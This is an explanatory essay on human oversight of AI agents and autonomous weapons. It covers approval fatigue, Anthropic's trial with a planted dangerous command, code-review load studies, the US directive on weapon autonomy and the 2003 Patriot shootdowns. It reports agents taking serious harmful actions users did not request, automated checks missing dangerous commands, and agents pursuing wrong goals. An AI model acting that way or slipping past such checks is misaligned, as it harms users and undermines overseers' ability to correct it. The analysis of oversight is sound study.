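# Moving human oversight from single machine decisions to objectives, audits and shutdown authority

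## What it means to oversee objectives instead of decisions

Human oversight of a machine means directing it, checking what it does, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. In the familiar form, a person approves or rejects each action before the machine takes it. Many institutions now propose that people instead set the machine's objectives and limits, check samples of its work afterwards, and keep the power to stop it, while the machine makes the individual decisions. Air-defence crews have worked roughly this way for decades. Whether to adopt this approach has become a pressing question for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them search a database, edit files, send messages or spend money without a person carrying out each step.

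In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a retailer gives an agent a backlog of customer complaints. The agent opens accounts, issues refunds, changes addresses and writes to customers, taking 2,000 actions in four hours, or about one every seven seconds.

Under per-action approval, which most people call "human in the loop", a clerk must approve each consequential action before the system takes it. If the system takes 2,000 actions in an afternoon, all of them count as consequential, and she spends thirty seconds on each, reviewing them would take nearly seventeen hours. If only one in ten counts, she needs an hour and forty minutes. That is feasible, but somebody has to decide beforehand which tenth she sees, and the other 1,800 actions go through without her approval.

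When the clerk is *on* the loop, the agent acts without waiting for her. She watches a feed of its actions and can interrupt. A wrong refund has probably gone out by the time she reads about it, so she can mostly prevent only later ones.

Under higher-level oversight (some writers say "human over the loop"), she may not be watching the agent at all, and nobody approves individual refunds. That morning her manager wrote down the agent's objective, which is to settle complaints under the returns policy, and its limits, which are to pay no refund above £100 and leave bank details alone. The next day a colleague audits the agent by comparing a hundred of its 2,000 actions with the policy. The manager also holds stop authority, meaning both the recognised right to suspend the agent and a working way to do it.

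The overseer here is the manager or the company she works for, not necessarily the person at the screen. Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the delegator, who grants the objective and the authority, from the operator, who may approve, monitor or take over on the delegator's behalf, in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents. They also distinguish both roles from the people affected by what the agent does. For example, a customer whose address the agent wrongly changed did not delegate anything, but needs some way to find out and complain.

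### The loop and the people around it

The loop in these phrases is the engineering control loop, in which a system senses, decides, acts and then senses again. A person is in the loop if the cycle cannot finish without them. Much of the current usage comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of in-the-loop weapons: "robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and fires by itself, but a supervisor can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop does so with no person involved. DiNapoli grants that "human in the loop" has appeal as a simplified way to convey some degree of direct human involvement, but the phrase does not specify how much.

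The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, defines it as a person having strategic oversight but no granular control. The guide adds that this person may have less ability to intervene than someone on the loop, or less information to base an intervention on.

European institutions call much the same role "human in command". The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's lawmakers, adopted an opinion on AI, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on 31 May 2017. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, wanted people to "retain control over these machines at all times". In the committee's announcement, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, she said that people should have not only technical control but also command over if, when and how anyone uses AI. Two years later, the European Commission's *Ethics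 guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group the Commission had set up, listed human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to secure oversight. The group acknowledged that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a lawyers' commentary, describes the human in command as supervising the system at a high level and able to decide when and how to use it. New Zealand guidance, the AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, emphasizes overall goals and effects on society.

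The military guide lists what a person loses by overseeing objectives instead of decisions, while the European texts list what she gains. The military description is the more useful starting point because it identifies what other safeguards must make up for. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recognises this need, stating that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs.

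### Levels of automation and the supervisor's job

The underlying ideas are older than the vocabulary, and they come from underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control submerged vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The lasting product of that work is a scale of ten levels of automation, which engineers have copied and amended ever since:

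| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job once the person hands it over | Everything up to that point |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approving |
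| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in good time | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Reading what arrives |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report | Nothing assured |

Level 5 is per-action approval, and level 6 is close to a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only when it is over, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in who controls the report. This difference matters a good deal for audits because an overseer can get the record at levels 7 and 8, but at level 9 she sees only what the machine selects, so a clean record proves very little.

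The scale ranks how a single job is handled, but has no place for the person who chose the job and set its limits. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses a review by Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, who accept several criticisms of such levels as a guide to human control, including that people lose track of the situation and that contexts change. The paper also takes from this review a division by time, which is more helpful here. People can make design decisions before operation, make operational decisions during it, and review past actions afterward, when they can no longer change them. Higher-level oversight moves human effort from the middle period to the other two, but people keep the authority to shut the system down during operation.

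Sheridan also divided the supervisor's job into functions, usually five: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. A list of his from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has six, with "programming" in place of teaching and a separate step for diagnosing problems. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

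An experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s makes the functions concrete. Suppose the operator wanted a nut off a bolt and into a box. Having planned the job, she taught it to the computer: she moved the arm to the nut, recorded the position, set the grip and the half-turn, and added a test. After each turn the arm would pull. If the resisting force came out above a set value, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again; if not, the arm carried the nut to the box. From then on one button ran the job. The operator monitored, and could intervene by pulling on a control stick or by pressing a stop button that halted all action until she signalled again. If the routine worked badly she edited it, which is the learning step. She approved no individual turn. The machine decided when the nut was off, by a test that she had chosen. (Taking over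 was awkward even then, because her control stick and the arm had usually drifted into different positions.)

Like that operator, the retailer's manager plans, teaches, intervenes and learns, but does little continuous monitoring. Monitoring was already the weak part of the operator's job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) says the new supervisory posts gave operators very high levels of responsibility and "very little to do".

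The undersea work was also based on the assumption that the supervisor understood the job better than the arm. Its engineers kept people in charge of higher-level planning because no available machine could do it.

### Three powers

The proposal gives people the power to set machines' objectives and limits, to audit the machines, and to stop them. Each power comes with a specific task, and the arrangement fails if any of these tasks is not done.

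The overseer must set objectives and limits that reflect her intention even in situations she did not foresee, and that actually constrain the system. A £100 cap that the payment software enforces will constrain the agent, but an instruction to treat customers fairly might not, depending on what the model does with it. The objectives must also be definite enough for an auditor to judge later whether the agent met them; otherwise the auditor can only report what happened.

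An audit must detect when the system departs from its objectives, including in ways nobody thought to list, and it must use records that the system cannot alter or select. The findings must then reach someone who can change the objectives or halt the work; otherwise a retailer, for example, could document wrong refunds without stopping them.

Authority to stop an agent has to work in time. The intervention delay is the time from the start of a harmful course of action to the moment a human order to stop takes effect. At the agent's pace, a ten-minute delay allows about eighty further actions. Most of the delay may pass before anyone knows there is a reason to stop, so even a perfect switch does little if the overseer first learns of the problem in the next day's audit. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

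Zhu and Cai's survey of evidence up to the end of August 2026 suggests that machines' reach has, to date, outgrown these powers. Researchers and companies provide more convincing evidence of new ways for agents to act than of verification, authorisation or recovery from mistakes. Zhu and Cai therefore propose widening what an agent may do only where evidence supports bounded authority, failure detection and safe recovery, among other conditions. They offer this only as a heuristic. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in fields from telecoms to banking. It hypothesises that trustworthiness depends on the fit between the authority an organisation grants to AI and the assurance, containment and oversight around it, and leaves this to later quantitative work to test.

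### Who proposes it, and for which reason

An international meeting on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026 produced the plainest recent statement of the proposal. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus, representing AI developers, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. According to the consensus, approving each of an agent's actions becomes impossible for people as the chains of action grow longer and more complex.

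The consensus calls for structured human decisions at intervention points, which the organisation using the agent should set according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Some actions would still wait for approval. For others, a person would monitor the agent, review finished actions in batches, or check them with help from an AI assistant. Approval requirements could loosen as an agent proves reliable. At the retailer, small refunds would go through immediately and be reviewed in a batch that evening, while a change of bank details would make the agent pause. Singapore's own framework for agents has four triggers for such a pause: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set.

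This is good evidence of what informed people recommend and what companies have begun to build, but weaker evidence that the arrangement works, because the contributors were collecting emerging practices that they describe as very uneven in maturity. They did have reports from developers that users who face constant prompts start approving them without looking.

Others start from the timing of operations. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers whether people can authorise a weapon's actions in advance, through a kind of contract covering a future situation, in wars that combine conventional forces with masses of autonomous systems. She has in mind both operations faster than any human can react and very slow ones. In software, the problem is a shortage of reviewers. One of Bosch and colleagues' interviewees, whose company makes crew-planning software for airlines, said AI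 generated 22 percent of its production code. The researchers also cite earlier work on the "validation burden", the problem that AI output grows faster than people's capacity to review it.

These arguments all rest on speed and numbers. A separate argument for the same move, easily confused with them, is that the overseer may be less able than the machine. The University of York's guidance on human control briefly distinguishes the two by stating that people can override a decision only where they have the time, the knowledge and the skills. Hiring more clerks of the same ability addresses only the shortage of time.

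To tell them apart, we can ask whether an overseer with unlimited time could judge if one of the agent's actions was right.

She can judge a refund, so sampling makes sense. Her verdicts on a hundred refunds will be sound, and she can infer something from them about the other 1,900 actions. But if she could not judge an item even with a month to spare, such as a change to a security system that no one on her staff can follow, a larger sample only adds more verdicts of the same poor quality. Setting objectives also works less well, because she may not foresee what a more capable system could do within the limits she wrote. And however well the shutdown mechanism works, someone has to recognise when to use it. The undersea engineers never faced this problem, because their supervisor was always the better judge of the job.

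The practices that the Singapore contributors collected mainly address the shortage of time and people. The contributors say these practices cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as built while effectively pursuing the wrong goals. They also report in the consensus that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations, so human staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

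## Why approving every action breaks down

Under per-action approval, the retailer's clerk can stop any wrong refund, because the agent cannot pay one until she clicks. Whether she does depends on how carefully she reads each prompt, including the three-hundredth of the day. People who must keep approving prompts to keep an agent working tend to stop paying close attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

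### How approval wears down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent usually has to oversee it while also trying to get her own work done with it. The clerk wants to clear the backlog, and frequent approval prompts slow that down.

Harmful actions are also rare. Suppose four of the agent's 2,000 actions are harmful. At thirty seconds an action, the clerk reads for more than four hours for each harmful action she finds, even if she finds all four. If she approves everything without looking, she makes the right decision 99.8 percent of the time. Careful and careless approval have the same result at almost every prompt, so she gets very little feedback on whether she is being careful. When she does approve a harmful action, a customer may take weeks to complain.

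The approval prompt gives the reviewer little information. It might show only that the agent plans to refund £85 to a certain card. To check whether the refund is right, she has to open the complaint, the order and the returns policy, which takes minutes. Agents that write software are even harder to check. The material that would explain an action includes the agent's reasoning, plans and exchanges with other components, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as dense, lengthy and quick to change or disappear.

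Habit also makes reviewers less careful. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic judgement from slow, deliberate judgement. People mostly use the fast kind for routine decisions and do not easily switch in the middle of a task. A harmful request that looks like the previous two hundred will probably get the same half-second of attention.

Reviewers may also approve bad actions because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A blog essay, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, recounts a flight-simulator experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. When an automated aid failed to raise an alert, the people relying on it missed 41 percent of the problems, while people working without an aid missed 3 percent. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites an online experiment by Biermann and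 colleagues whose participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Anchoring adds to the effect because people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, and an approval prompt always shows the system's answer first.

Showing the clerk fewer prompts should relieve her fatigue. It would do much less about automation bias, which can affect the first prompt of the morning. (Long reliance on agents may also erode the skills she needs to judge their work.)

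### The August 2026 trial

The most direct measurement of approval comes from the AI developer Anthropic, shortly before it reduced its reliance on approval in its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it used to ask the user before each action. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on three of its subscription plans would instead start in a mode where an automated check allows or blocks each action.

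Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a trial. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

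Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6 percent. Early in a session they refused about 17 percent of the time, and after 50 or more earlier prompts about 5 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The remaining cases follow by subtraction:

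| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Companies often propose keeping human approval as a second check behind an automated one. In this trial, human approval would have added very little. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

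The 17 percent matters more than the 5 percent, because fatigue within the session can explain the drop between them but not why about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, trusted the agent, not understood the command, or not cared. The trial cannot separate these causes, and showing people fewer prompts would remove only some of them.

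The testers were probably less careful than people are with their own code, because they had nothing to lose by approving a deletion in a mock environment. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, and nobody knows which effect was larger. This objection applies less to the decline over a session, since all the testers worked under the same conditions. But Anthropic does not report how many of them met the planted command late in a session, so the 5 percent figure may come from a small group.

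Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was changing its product's default and advertised in the same announcement that business customers who adopt the new mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. The count of 143 out of 1,053 should not be dismissed for that reason, but somebody else should repeat the trial with people working on their own projects. The software developer Simon Willison also wants more independent confirmation, in his case of the company's claims about resistance to attack. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the new mode is better than constant prompting, but notes that the check let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

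Alongside the trial, Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of single permission prompts in ordinary use. On its own, that figure is weak evidence about users' attention, because a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if 97 percent of prompts were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The settings people choose are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Staff at an organisation that relies on these prompts as its safeguard may already have turned them off.

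Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read the plans but not that they are good at catching dangerous ones. People also reject plans because they prefer a different design or realize they forgot to mention something, and these reasons may be far more common than safety concerns. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous plan, as the vendor did with a dangerous command, and Anthropic reports no such test.

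The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those under the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more harm even when approval helps. The trial is stronger evidence than this comparison because it gave every tester and the automated check the same kind of task.

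### Users who stop approving and start watching

Six months before the trial, Anthropic had published a study of how people oversee its agents in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Over the same progression people interrupted the agent more: users with around ten sessions did so in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

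Anthropic infers that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. A newcomer who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. These experienced users have each moved from in the loop to on the loop by changing a setting.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of oversight than it appears. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report in The Decoder, observes that experienced users grant agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Even at an interruption rate of 9 percent, about ten turns in eleven finish uninterrupted. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had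 already received enough help. The study does not count how many interruptions prevented harm. Users who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to stay, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect who remained. Anthropic adds that some users may have been adjusting the default to suit a preference they always had.

Anthropic also found less human involvement in more complex tasks when it looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87 percent of actions had some form of human involvement. On the most complex, such as writing a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run), the figure was 67 percent. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which would mean that approval is most common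 on simple tasks, where it matters least.

### Code review under load

A permission prompt may be a poor example of human approval, because it asks for an instant yes or no about a fragment of work. Code review is a better example, since the reviewer sees the whole change and can spend hours on it. A programmer submits a change to shared software as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments on it, and approves it or asks for revisions. Coding agents now submit pull requests too, so it is possible to check whether approval still works when people have more context and time.

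In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public software projects during 2025. They sorted each person's reviews by date and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of reviews in the earliest tenth to 42.4 percent in the latest. Requests for changes fell by half, from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

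Yu and colleagues tested several versions of the obvious rival explanation, that the agents got better. The typical size of a pull request stayed flat, so reviewers were not simply receiving easier work. A reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

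Yu and colleagues favour habituation over earned trust as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also commented less. This inference is weaker than they suggest, because reviewers mostly comment on faults. If the code had fewer faults, an equally careful reviewer would comment less and approve more often. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. The data are consistent with a loss of scrutiny but do not prove one. They also show a much slower decline than one would expect from the permission prompts. Even in the latest tenth, more than half of the reviews did not end in approval. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because work was waiting in a queue.

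*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the review queue at an unnamed, mid-sized software firm, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. Ten months later the firm had roughly met that goal. The total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

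| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so on these figures the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, a larger increase than the shares alone show.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while her approvals without a written comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review stayed about the same as the work increased, and the extra pull requests were approved with a click or went to a machine. In this case, more frequent requests for approval weakened oversight even though reviewers could read the whole change.

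He and colleagues also found evidence on the other side. The share of the firm's pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, whereas it should have risen if thinner review had let through a flood of bad code. In the fortnight after an AI-written change, developers did not open bug fixes more often than new features. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, though their measures would miss security holes, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain over time. Another possibility, less comfortable for defenders of approval, is that the lost human reviews had been catching few problems, or that automated reviews caught those problems instead.

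When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, they found that those labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to completion. AI authorship therefore did not lead reviewers to approve code without scrutiny. This fits poorly with the account in *Habituation at the Gate* and suggests that this firm's problem was volume more than misplaced trust.

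Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on how general this is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI software from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review solves the volume problem. Its interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they are already struggling with volume.

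### Laws that require a human

Governments were writing human approval into law well before coding agents existed. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight for algorithms used in government. He argues that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing. The evidence he reviews suggests that people cannot do it as the policies intend. In many settings, they are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and at deciding whether to correct it.

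His second criticism follows from this and is more original. He argues that an oversight requirement that does not work is worse than useless because it makes a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency challenged on whether it should buy a risk-scoring system at all can reply that an official makes the final decision. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who had neither the time nor the information to catch the error.

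The trial figures make this argument stronger than it was in 2022. A company could truthfully certify that a person approved every command its agent ran, even if that person refused only one in seven dangerous commands.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight," which has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and show that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public must then have a chance to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency may adopt the tool. Walter proposes a narrower version of this rule, under which human monitors are used only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that particular case.

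The best part of this remedy is the burden of proof, which also applies to the alternatives to per-action approval. An organisation that replaces approval with audits and stop authority would also have to show that its auditors find faults and that its stop orders arrive in time. Review before adoption is harder to carry over. Green had in mind public agencies adopting a particular algorithm, which a legislature or council can take its time examining. Vendors update agents every few months, so a review before adoption may soon be out of date, and a private retailer answers to no comparable public body.

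### Saving approval for what cannot be undone

Defenders of approval can accept nearly all of this and still argue for keeping it for some actions. Almost all the failures in these studies occur when people approve large numbers of mostly harmless actions. The defenders would have people approve only the few actions that nobody can reverse, and approve them slowly. The Singapore consensus recommends pauses of this kind, and Mitchell and colleagues, who are highly critical of current practice, want developers to build in friction at well-chosen moments. Anthropic has moved most approvals to a machine but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

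Asking the clerk to approve only irreversible actions might make her workload manageable. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appear irreversible. If that rate held at the retailer, she would see 16 of the 2,000 actions, or one every quarter of an hour. She could spend five minutes on each, with the complaint and the order open beside her, for a total of an hour and twenty minutes.

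But it probably would not hold at the retailer. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where an agent can usually undo an edit. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the retailer's agent does all afternoon. If a quarter of its actions are messages, the clerk would have 500 irreversible actions to review, which would take her more than forty hours at five minutes each. Her manager would again have to choose which ones need her approval.

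Small reversible steps can also have a permanent effect together. The agent can change back any single address it has altered, but if it alters three hundred and the parcels go out, correcting the records will not bring the parcels back. Anthropic's estimate cannot capture this, because the study scored actions individually and could not reconstruct the sequences they belonged to.

Testers who had seen few prompts still approved the dangerous command about 83 percent of the time, so making approvals rare would not have helped them much. Slow approval might have, since the proposal also gives people more context, more time and a reason to care, all of which the trial's testers mostly lacked. None of these studies planted a harmful action among a handful of slow, well-documented approvals, so the reply is a reasonable inference, with some suggestive support from the fact that users reject 39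 percent of plans.

The retailer could test this itself. It would send changes to bank details to a colleague who has no backlog. She would read the complaint and decide what should happen before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't anchor her judgment. Every few weeks, the manager would slip in a false request, with the payment disabled, and count how often she refuses these requests.

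## Supervised weapons as the working model

Navies and armies encountered the limits of approving each action separately decades before software companies did. Several missiles can reach a ship within the same minute, and a crew that deliberates over each one may be killed before it finishes. Air-defence crews therefore set the conditions for firing in advance, let the machine fire, and keep a veto. Their experience is some of the best evidence on how this arrangement works under pressure, and it includes the deaths of three British and American airmen in 2003.

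### One engagement

Since 1980 the US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. It has used the gun in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles. A person normally controls the Phalanx directly, but the operator can switch on an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can track and engage, as Michael Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Horowitz is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023.

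By the time the operator turns the switch, people have made most of the decisions. A commander has authorised the gun's use to protect this ship. The rules of engagement, standing orders on when a force may shoot, define what counts as hostile. The crew has chosen the sector in which the gun may fire and the speed and course that make an object a target. On ships with Aegis, the Navy's larger system for controlling radars and missiles, crews write such conditions as if-then rules. The crew of a Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile battery, chooses between a mode in which an operator must order each launch and one in which the computer launches unless an operator stops it.

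The machine does the rest. It searches the sky, picks an object out of the clutter, estimates its speed and course, checks these against the crew's criteria, ranks it against other threats, and fires when it calculates that a hit is possible.

A hypothetical example shows how long an operator has to use the veto. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the radar detects it 15 kilometres away, 50 seconds before it hits the ship. If the gun can only reach the last two kilometres, the operator has 43 seconds before it opens fire and about seven afterwards. A missile three times as fast leaves 14 seconds before the gun fires and two afterwards. If five of the slower missiles arrive together, the operator has less than nine seconds for each before the gun fires, and the radar needs part of that time to identify what it is tracking.

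She also has a strong reason not to use the veto. Wrongly letting the gun fire may kill a friendly pilot, but if she stops it when the threat is real, she and everyone else aboard may die within a minute. An operator who is unsure will therefore tend to let the gun fire.

### What the American directive requires

The United States governs these weapons through the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the first version from 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition.

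The directive's glossary also defines a narrower class, operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Their operators must be able to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the class more loosely, as weapons whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement. This description would include a weapon that its operator could stop only after the damage had become unacceptable, which the directive's definition excludes.

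The central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This judgement covers how, when, where and why a force will use the weapon, but it does not require manual control.

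The directive also does not require anyone to approve each shot. Horowitz points out that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". They wanted an informed human decision before the use of force, with an accountable person behind it. He blames some of the confusion on senior officials, who occasionally speak of a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The exception he names is nuclear weapons, for which a 2022 policy review included a commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions.

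Instead of requiring approval, the directive sets conditions on design, testing and training. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area commanders intended; if it cannot, it must break off or prompt an operator for more input. Operators need a clear display of the system's status and a clear procedure for switching functions on and off.

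Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval by three senior officials, one before formal development and another before fielding. If engineers substantially change the algorithms, or commanders want to use the weapon for a different mission or against different targets, the officials must review it again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

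Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select "materiel targets" such as missiles, not people. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Horowitz justifies exempting defensive systems on the grounds that militaries have used them for decades and the ordinary reviews are enough. This is a reasonable argument, but the exemption applies to the attacks that leave an operator the least time to intervene. It also depends on whether the weapon classifies targets correctly, because a weapon restricted to missiles will fire on a crewed aircraft that it misclassifies as a missile.

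The senior review may have done little in its early years. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The review may still have had some effect if programme managers avoided designs that would have triggered it, but nobody outside the department can check. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver.

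### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi missiles in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the approaching aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

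The board found several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending jet could match them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably failed without warning the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the object as its flight path changed.

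A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery because he believed a hostile radar had locked on to him. The strike damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the event in his book *Army of None* (2018). The unit was keeping its launchers on standby so that no missile could launch without a further human step. Then the display falsely showed an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired two interceptors as soon as launchers were available.

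Per-action approval failed in the Tornado case. The operators themselves decided to fire, with little information besides the computer's classification. On 2 April, by contrast, the crew thought they could still decide whether to fire, but their veto depended on a combination of two settings, and an order meant as preparation removed that veto.

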